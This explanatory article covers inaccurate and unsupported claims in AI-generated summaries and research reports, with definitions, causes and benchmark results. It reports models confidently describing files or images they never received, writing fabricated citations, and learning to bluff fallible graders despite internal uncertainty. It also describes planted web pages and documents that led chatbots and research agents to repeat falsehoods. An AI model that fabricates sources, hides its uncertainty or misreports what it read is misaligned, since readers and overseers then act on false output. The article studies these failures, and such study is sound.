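# Inaccurate and unverified claims in AI-generated summaries and reports

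## What counts as an error in a generated summary or report?

People use language models to condense documents and write reports with references, such as digests of medical records, briefings on company filings and surveys of research. Some of the sentences in these texts are false. Others may well be true but have no support in the source documents, and often nobody has checked them. The common name for both is "hallucination". Some computer scientists dislike the word because it likens a program to a mind. Those who use it define it in several incompatible ways, so researchers can disagree about whether the same sentence is an error.

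### How the tools write

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, which leaves a good deal of general knowledge in its internal numbers. To produce a summary, the model continues a text made up of the document and an instruction to summarise it. Training makes the summary likely to match the document, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about "Paris 2024" for which a model still favours the word "Tokyo", because what it retains from training outweighs the passage.

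Many older summarisers were extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the document, while abstractive summarisers write new ones. *FEQA* (2020) describes extractive summarisers as largely faithful because they copy, and reports that the abstractive models of the time made more factual errors as their sentences shared fewer words with the document. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how heavily models reworded and found that factuality generally fell as rewording rose, at a rate that depended partly on the training data. Summarisers also differ in how much they reword. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, ran four small summarisers on 50 BBC articles. Two of them took about 97% of their words from the article,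 and another took 68%.

Copying a sentence word for word ensures only that the sentence matches its source. A summary that reprints "The trial met its main goal" but omits the next sentence, on side effects, is misleading even though it contains nothing false.

Commonly used tools differ mainly in how easily a reader can get back to the source. A single-document summariser condenses one document, so anyone can compare the summary with the original. A tool with retrieval first searches a collection, such as a company's policies, and gives the model the passages that best match the question. The model then writes its answer, and the source is whatever passages the search returned.

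A research agent repeats the search many times. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version in which the model can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. The pages accumulate in a pool of evidence, and the model then writes a report from the question and the pool. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising across this class of tools, which includes products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

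Two features of the loop make its reports harder to trace. Most of these agents work from the live web rather than a fixed collection, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, so a page can change or vanish after the report cites it. And a simple retrieval tool typically uses fetched passages directly, but *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as compressing them into intermediate analyses that later steps reuse. A sentence in the final report may therefore be based on the agent's notes about a page rather than on the page itself.

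### Faithful is one thing, factual another

Take a short source text, invented for the purpose:

> In 2025 the fund returned 4.2% before fees, against 5.1% for its benchmark. Subject to approval, the manager will cut the annual fee from 0.9% to 0.7% in 2026.

(A benchmark is the index investors use to judge a fund.) A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The first sentence above contains two claims, one about the fund's return and one about the benchmark's. The source is the document or documents that a summary or report is supposed to represent. Faithfulness is how well the generated text agrees with its source, and factuality is how well it agrees with the world.

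In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the difference between the faithfulness and factuality tests for answers to quiz-style questions. If $R$ is the reference text and $c$ is a claim, $R \models c$ means that the reference provides enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains even one claim for which $R \not\models c$. It fails the factuality test only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a name, date or number, is untrue. The tests can give different results because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it.

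The tests' results match for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if a summary of the fund text includes the words "founded in 1998" and the fund did open that year, the phrase is factual but unfaithful, because the text doesn't give the date.

The choice of test affects the grades. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had language models grade the same answers. For most combinations of grader and answering model, switching the grading instructions from the faithfulness test to the factuality test brought the grades closer to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues note that the faithfulness test is still often the right one for summaries.

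The opposite mismatch, a faithful summary of a false source, is easy to produce. If an accountant types 4.2% instead of the correct 2.4%, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a page on his personal site ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. "Every word is a lie," Germain wrote of the page, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated the claims about his hot-dog-eating skill to users.

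Zhu and colleagues tested research agents for the same weakness under controlled conditions. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated credible-looking documents supporting it, and added them to the material the agents could retrieve. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rebutted it. The average rate of endorsement was 0% with no planted document and 54.7% with one. The planted documents usually looked like research papers from prestigious institutions, so the 54.7% figure applies when an agent retrieves a convincing falsehood and doesn't measure how often that happens. Yet five language models with web search had each correctly flagged every document in the set when asked only whether it was misleading. Three of those five were the models that drove the open-source agents in the experiment.

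### One summary with five errors

Here is a bad summary of the fund text, also invented:

> The fund, founded in 1998, returned 4.2% in 2025, beating its benchmark. The manager will cut the annual fee to 0.7% in 2026, as Marlow and Adeyemi recommend in "Fee Pressure in Active Funds" (2024).

| Error | Words in the summary | Matching words in the source | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "beating its benchmark" | 4.2%, "against 5.1% for its benchmark" | An investor stays in a fund that lagged by 0.9 percentage points |
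| Addition | "founded in 1998" | None | A reader credits the fund with a long record that it may not have |
| Lost condition | "will cut the annual fee" | "Subject to approval" | A client with 100,000 invested budgets for a saving of 200 a year that may never come |
| Omission | "returned 4.2%" | "before fees" | A saver compares the figure with a rate that already allows for costs |
| Fabricated reference | Marlow and Adeyemi (2024) | None; no such work exists | An adviser repeats the citation to a client or regulator who looks it up |

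By omitting those two words, the summary makes the investment look better than a savings account paying 3.8%. The savings account would have been the better choice, because the investor kept roughly 3.3% after a fee of 0.9%.

Omissions are also hard to define. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. The unqualified phrase "returned 4.2%" could perhaps count as an unsupported claim, since it may imply a return after fees. But if the summary leaves out the whole sentence about the fee, its remaining claims are no less accurate, and the reader never learns that the fee may fall.

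Every summary leaves things out, so calling something an omission requires a judgement about what the reader needs. Work on clinical notes shows how much that judgement can vary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, define an omission as information that the consultation established but the note fails to record. Read literally, this definition includes many trivial details. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, count only clinically important information, and estimate importance from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Readers' needs also differ. In a report of investment returns, the words "before fees" matter a great deal to a saver but little to an analyst who always works with returns before fees.

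Dropped qualifiers deserve a separate label because the summary keeps the claim and changes only its strength. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about this error, including whether a summary has presented a speculative idea as an established fact. In finance, the qualifier is often the important part. For *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY built test documents full of phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval". Dropping that phrase turns "may acquire" into "will acquire".

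Pawar and colleagues list ten error types, most of which subdivide the five in the table. A contradiction can swap one company for another, get a number wrong, drop a "not", or misdate an event. An addition can be an invented detail, an invented cause, or a conclusion that the document never draws. Two other types, merging and over-generalising, are harder to spot because every detail comes from the source. In a merging error, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a bond operation in Frankfurt, but the summary describes it as expanding both businesses in both cities. In an over-generalisation, a 12% rise among retail clients in one region during one quarter becomes a 12% rise. The list does not cover facts that the summary leaves out entirely, because Pawar and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that the summary contains.

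Unlike other additions, a fabricated reference imitates the evidence a careful reader would look for. It is also a different error from citing a real work that does not support the claim. A reader can quickly detect a fabricated reference by opening the link, but has to read the cited work to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

### Where "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from

Much of the research literature uses another pair of labels, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied them in the first large human study of the problem. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. One article in the study concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan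 as his likely main rival. A model that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error, and a model that renamed Goldsmith "Nigel" made an extrinsic one.

The team took 500 BBC articles and collected a one-sentence summary of each from four systems, plus the BBC journalist's own. Three trained annotators judged each summary against its article. Counting only the words on which all three agreed, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic errors were far more common (63% to 72% of summaries) than intrinsic ones (17% to 20%). These systems are long obsolete, so their rates are only of historical interest. The result for the journalists is still relevant. Hallucinations also appeared in 76.9% of their sentences, nearly always because the writer had added background that the article left out.

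Maynez and colleagues did not consider a true addition an error if it fit both the document and established background knowledge, though they found that over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that a rule against all additions penalises human writers most, because they tend to add context deliberately while models tend to make it up. This objection is fair for journalism but much weaker for a summary of a fund document or a patient record, where the reader assumes each sentence comes from the document and may act on that assumption. A writer who wants to add a fact such as a founding date can cite a separate source for it.

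The labels have changed meaning since 2020. The article neither confirmed nor contradicted that Khan was a former mayor, so that error would not count as intrinsic under *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which reserves the term for direct contradictions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that HalluLens, a set of hallucination tests, calls a hallucination intrinsic if the material supplied with the request does not support it, and extrinsic if the model's training data does not support it. The fund's founding date is therefore extrinsic by the 2020 definition and intrinsic by the HalluLens one, which makes "contradiction" and "addition" safer terms.

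### Inaccurate and unverified

An inaccurate claim is false, whereas an unverified claim is one that nobody has checked and may be accurate. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether anyone has checked it. "Unverified" is broader than a category in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) for statements that no known evidence can confirm. It also covers claims that could be checked but haven't been, such as a fund's founding date that nobody has looked up in a public register.

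Suppose 1998 turns out to be correct. The adviser who had already copied the date into a client letter was lucky. Yu and colleagues make a related point about research agents, which can reach a correct answer through an invalid process. For example, an agent may have relied on a search snippet without opening the page, or filled a gap in its evidence with something it learned in training. The same process will produce a wrong date for another fund, stated just as confidently. If nineteen of a report's twenty claims are right, a reader who doesn't know which one is wrong has to check all twenty or accept the risk on each. And if a regulator asks where the date came from, the adviser will have no good answer, even though the date is right.

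## Why do these tools state false things with confidence?

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If the software gives it the wrong page of a document, or no document at all, the model can still continue from the user's request, and the result usually reads as smoothly as a correct report. Suppose an analyst uploads a fund's annual report and asks for a summary that compares its fees with those of similar funds. Software has to open the file, extract the text, fit it into the model's input, search for the other funds and pass the results to the model. The model then has to pick out the right facts, avoid mixing up the funds and attach the right references. Any of these steps can fail without the summary showing any sign of it.

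### The file that never arrived

Some PDFs are scans, which are pictures of pages with no text for simple software to extract. Other files exceed the model's input limit, so the software keeps the beginning and drops the rest. A link may lead to a login page instead of the document. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay published by Hetzscholdt (2026) and bylined to Anthropic's model Claude, describes all three problems and adds that the software often passes on the empty or shortened text with no error message. The model then has only the request, the filename and its general knowledge of what such documents contain, which is enough to write a plausible summary.

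A file cut short is arguably worse than a missing one. If the software drops everything after page 40 and the fee cut appears on page 60, the summary will omit it, and spot-checking the summary's sentences won't reveal the omission.

Many tests of missing inputs use images, because a tester can remove an image and leave the question intact. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories, including medical ones, and then left out the images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included instructions that evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Implying that the image is present seems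 to affect how models answer. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when the team told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when the prompt let it proceed as if the image were there.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The invented diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A model that never received a company's profit warning might invent bad news in the same way, though the study didn't test text files.

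OpenAI runs a similar test on its own models. It takes CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, deletes every chart and counts how often the model answers anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 87% for the older o3 model and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. During GPT-5's training, OpenAI had set it tasks that were impossible or lacked a key input, and rewarded it for admitting as much. The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, has these figures for the next two versions:

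| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Deleted chart, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model answer "there is no chart". That explains the gap between the two formats in GPT-5.2, but the rate under the lenient format also rose by 20 points, and the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. A report template with a box for "year founded" could have the same effect as those prompts.

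The browsing test is closest to what happens to a research agent when a website is down. o3's rate on that test was 61%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the products should do better than the models alone. Still, a tenfold gap between two models from the same company means a buyer can't assume much from last year's results.

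A single answer doesn't show whether the model used its input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares the model's answer to a question about an image with its answer to the same question when the image is removed. If the two answers hardly differ, the image probably contributed little. An analyst could run the same test with an attachment.

### From the right file to the wrong sentence

Even if the file arrives intact, the tool still has to find the passages relevant to the request, and search software commonly ranks passages by how closely they resemble it. The fund's 2024 and 2025 reports are probably similar in nearly every sentence, so the 2024 passage can easily rank first. The model then accurately copies last year's return into a sentence about this year. Many tools also cut documents into short passages before searching them. If the heading "All returns before fees" falls in one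 passage and the figures in another, the search may return only the figures, so the model can't preserve the qualifier.

Long inputs cause problems even when the software doesn't cut any text. To compute each new word, a model gives different weights to the words that came before, and in a 200-page file a single "subject to approval" is weighted against perhaps 100,000 other words. A tool that accepts a long file therefore may not use all of it. Some tools avoid long inputs by summarising the file in pieces and then summarising the summaries, but each round can drop a qualifier. If each round kept it 90% of the time, it would remain after three rounds only 73% of the time. A research agent that condenses pages into notes, and then notes into a report, can lose qualifiers in the same way.

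What the model learned in training can also outweigh the source. Zhang and colleagues, whose "Paris 2024" example appeared earlier, measure the source's influence by computing the next-word probabilities with and without it, then scoring the difference from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the source barely changed the prediction, either because it agreed with what the model had already learned or because the model made little use of it.

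They also compared several methods of pushing a model towards a supplied passage, using questions whose passages deliberately conflict with what models learn in training. The best method reached about 74% accuracy on two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B. The team's own method, which did well on ordinary summaries, reached at most 36% and 26% on those two. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. But the experiment shows that a correct passage in the input doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when a method is used to make the model favour that passage.

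When a model fills gaps from background knowledge, it tends to supply whatever is typical. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites work in which models given Arabic text filled in ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. Facts that depart from the usual pattern, such as an unusually low drug dose or a fund that changed its manager last month, are often the reason somebody wanted a summary, and they are probably the facts most at risk of being misstated in it.

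A model can produce a merged claim even when every passage is correct and it uses only those passages. Suppose another fund sells two classes of shares. One passage gives a return of 4.2% for the class open to the public, and a second gives a fee of 0.7% for the class open only to pension funds. "The fund returned 4.2% and charges 0.7%" describes an investment that nobody can buy. The model receives both passages as one run of text, and the finished sentence doesn't show which passage each number came from unless the tool adds a link. Citing both documents may make the error harder to catch, because a reader will find 4.2% in one and 0.7% in the other.

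### References written from memory

A tool can copy the author, title and address of a reference from a record that a search returned, or it can have the model write the reference word by word, like any other sentence. If the model writes it without a record in its input, it relies only on patterns learned in training.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek invented another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama invented a third, at MIT in 2007.

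All three titles sound right because much of a reference is predictable. The format is fixed, papers in a field tend to use the same words, and people in machine learning often do study at those universities. But the exact title is arbitrary, and the training text may have contained it only once or twice. The invented "Fee Pressure in Active Funds" by Marlow and Adeyemi is the kind of reference this produces. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave references to non-existent articles as a standard example of the problem.

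Research agents can still produce false citations, although fetching real pages should make this less likely. If an agent reduces a page to the note "studies find that fees are falling" and loses the record of where it came from, the model has to match the note to some other page or rely on memory. OpenAI counts fabricated citations as a form of deception when it monitors its models. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, all forms of deception together made up 1.6% of a large sample of pre-release ChatGPT traffic.

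### Why the wording gives no warning

These tools use the same calculation to produce a sentence whether or not the source supports it. Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was in the requested format, and anyone who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

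The probabilities a model assigns to words can help indicate whether a statement is accurate, but readers don't see them. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, but less well after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Other research that Kalai and colleagues cite finds signals of accuracy in a model's internal workings. So software may be able to extract some measure of doubt, but a reader can't get it from the tone. Even a hedge such as "approximately" may be there only because similar sentences usually contain one.

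### A test that rewards guessing

Developers could in principle train a model to write "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why models guess instead, covering both pretraining and the tests developers use afterwards.

They show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can act as a sorter, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ the share of statements that the sorter mislabels, in a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

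$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For birthdays, every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the fraction is tiny. Ordinary pretraining also keeps $\delta$ small. A model whose sorter mislabels 10% of birthday statements will therefore get roughly 20% or more wrong when it writes them.

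Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out an unfamiliar one from the others, however many it has learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts never occur in the training text from the share that occur exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays occur only once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

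Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

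They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 here, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain. At 90% it can expect $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ and should answer.

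Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much grading can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5's small reasoning model got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would average about −2.0 per question and the GPT-5 model about −0.6. This comparison is a little unfair to both models because their instructions didn't mention a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues insist that instructions should state it.

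*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in *Nature*, again traces unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests. This argument doesn't imply that hallucinations are inevitable. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language version, accepts that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but points out that a model can decline to answer.

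### How much of this applies to summaries?

The argument about birthdays concerns facts that a model has to recall, but in a summary the facts are in the input. A model can copy the fund's 4.2% return even if that figure never appeared in its training text. So the estimate based on facts that occur only once in that text is little help in predicting whether the model will copy the figure correctly. It remains relevant to anything the model adds from memory, such as the founding date or a reference.

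The inequality allows for a prompt, which can contain a document. But it implies many errors only if the model is poor at distinguishing valid summaries of that document from invalid ones, and the mathematics can't establish whether it is. Kalai and colleagues give a small example of a model failing even though the prompt contained all the information it needed. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. One likely reason is that models process text in fragments, such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", rather than letter by letter. Misreading a table in a company filing seems closer to this than to failing to recall a birthday, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search may not help with such errors.

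The argument about grading applies better to some requests than to others. An exam question demands an answer, but a summary can usually omit the founding date without anyone noticing, so a guess gains little. The pressure to guess returns when the request has a field to fill in, as the jump in GPT-5.2's deleted-chart rate under strict formats suggests, or when a research agent has to answer a question but its searches are inconclusive. Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in the second case.

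Their framework also concerns factuality rather than faithfulness, so a true founding date would count as valid even if it isn't in the source. Dropping "before fees" might count as valid too.

The count of ten tests also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. OpenAI's deleted-chart results suggest that grading matters, since the rate fell steeply after the company rewarded models for admitting failure. However, o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, and the rate was high again by GPT-5.2. The incentive is clearly real, but it probably explains less than lost context and misreading do when a model summarizes a document it has received.

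### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models reason at length before they answer, but more reasoning doesn't always make their summaries more accurate. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested eight explicit reasoning strategies and three models with built-in reasoning on eight collections of documents. The explicit strategies often brought summaries closer to reference summaries but could weaken their factual grounding. Built-in reasoning tended to do the opposite. Letting the models with built-in reasoning think for longer didn't reliably improve their summaries, and sometimes made them less factually consistent.

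Yuan and Zhang suspect over-elaboration. Summarising is mostly a matter of leaving things out and keeping the rest intact, while a long chain of reasoning produces inferences and connections that can slip into the final text. If a document reports the fund's poor return and its planned fee cut, a model might infer that the manager is cutting the fee *because* of the poor return, which is a sensible guess, but that link isn't in the document.

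In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI instead attributes this confidence to the rewards used in training. Models can learn to sound overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, "even if their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty", because a successful bluff earns a high reward. If over-elaboration is the cause, errors should increase as the same model reasons for longer, which is roughly what Yuan and Zhang sometimes found. If rewards are the cause, doubts should appear in the reasoning but not in the report. OpenAI monitors for that mismatch and counts it as a kind of deception. Both explanations could easily be right.

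Reasoning helps when a model has to work something out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters in the word DEEPSEEK by spelling it out. Reasoning may also help a model compare 4.2% with 5.1% or add up four quarters of sales, even if it doesn't help condense a long narrative.

The reasoning that some tools show is weak evidence that the model read the user's file, though users may take it as proof. This is true even when the reasoning mentions a specific detail such as "the table on page 12". Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with extended reasoning switched on. Without any images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Their reasoning often described an image that would lead to the chosen answer, and it looked no different from reasoning about a real one. The team then trained a small text-only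 model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It outscored the leading models, and it outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

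## How often are generated summaries and reports wrong?

Published error rates for AI-generated text range from about 3% to more than 50%. Some tools make fewer errors than others, but much of the range comes from what the researchers counted. The same batch of reports can have an error rate of 1% or 100%, depending on whether the rate is the share of claims that are wrong or the share of reports that contain at least one wrong claim.

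### Errors per claim and errors per report

Suppose a tool writes 100 reports of 100 claims each, and 100 of those 10,000 claims are wrong. The error rate per claim is 1%, but the share of reports with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors are in one report, to 100%, if each report has one.

If errors are independent, the result lies between those extremes. When each claim is wrong with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others, all $n$ claims in a report are right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is therefore

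$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary of 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a report of 100 claims has a 63% chance. For a 100-claim report to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the tool could get only about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

Real errors often share a cause, so they aren't independent. A search that returns the wrong year's report can make every figure in a summary wrong. A research agent that misreads a page and records the mistake in its notes can repeat it in several sentences. The average number of errors per report is still $np$, but clustering puts them in fewer reports than the formula predicts, with more errors in each. A reader who finds one wrong figure has good reason to distrust the figures near it.

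The value of $p$ is also an average over easy and hard claims, so a tool that almost never gets a company's name wrong may still often misstate the conditions of the company's merger.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a well-known public ranking of models by how faithfully they summarise. It gives every model the same texts and asks for a summary of each that uses only information in the text and is no more than 20% of the text's length. Vectara's own checker then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the percentage of summaries, rather than sentences, that count as hallucinated, so a rate of 5% means one summary in 20.

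A model may also reply that it cannot summarise a text. Vectara leaves those texts out of the hallucination rate but publishes a separate answer rate, so readers can see if a model has improved its score by skipping hard texts.

The original leaderboard used 1,000 texts, and over two years the leading models' scores became close together at the top. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the set with about 7,700 new texts, which it keeps private. They come from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and the longest have 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words). About half are simple, such as a first-person article on panic attacks. The others are more complex, and Vectara's example is a manual page explaining how the voltages on sixteen pins determine how a chip starts up.

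Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, or about one summary in seven. These scores date from the test's launch, and newer models have since overtaken most of those listed, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a tool.

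The models hadn't gotten worse. Vectara found consistently higher error rates on complex texts than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer texts. Length may matter partly because, under the 20% limit, longer texts can have longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. At an error rate of 0.5% per claim, a summary of 10 claims would contain an error about 5% of the time, and one of 40 claims about 18% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Vectara's checker scores each summary as a whole and doesn't count claims.

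A low rate on this board doesn't mean that a summary is complete, and the ranking depends heavily on one checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper partly from Vectara, introduces a second board that uses a different checker, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a model that judges each output using hallucinations already labelled in several models' outputs for the same article. It agreed with human judgements notably more often than existing automated methods did.

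### FACTS Grounding

To pass Google's FACTS Grounding test, an answer must be useful as well as faithful to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's second version. Each task combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to rely only on that document, and a human-written request. The request may be for a summary, an answer to a question about the document, or a rewrite of it.

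Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, first check whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. Cheng and colleagues average the two judges' verdicts because models tend to rate their own output more favourably. The same judges then check whether the response addresses the request, and a response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate. In one of their examples, the request is to summarise the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" counts as inaccurate because it gives no reasons, even though nothing in it is false.

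In December 2025 the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of the tasks, so it failed about a quarter of them. OpenAI's o3 passed on 36.2%. Four of the 15 also appear by name in Vectara's account of its launch results:

| Model | FACTS Grounding: responses that passed | Vectara: summaries hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | Over 10% |
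| Grok 4 | 54.7% | Over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on FACTS Grounding, in a near tie for second place, but missed Vectara's top 25. This is partly because Vectara's field is larger and includes many small models. The tests also reward different behaviour. The safest approach to Vectara's test is probably to write a short summary that stays close to a few sentences of the text. The same approach could fail the second stage of FACTS Grounding, where many of the requests call for a full answer. Longer answers contain more claims, so the higher failure rates on FACTS Grounding are unsurprising.

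Vectara grades responses with one specialised checker and a fixed cut-off, while FACTS Grounding uses two general-purpose models, each of which matched human raters on roughly three responses in four. Small gaps between models therefore don't mean much on either leaderboard. Vectara's test is the closer match for someone who wants short digests of long documents, and FACTS Grounding is closer for someone who asks detailed questions about a company filing.

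### Google's AI Overviews

The models in both rankings are given a clean document, but Google's system has to find sources before it can write an AI Overview, the summary that appears above many of its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

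The cited pages directly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0%, about one claim in nine, lacked support:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources named. Xu and colleagues label these claims "omitted", although they are additions to the source.
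- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, when its source explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
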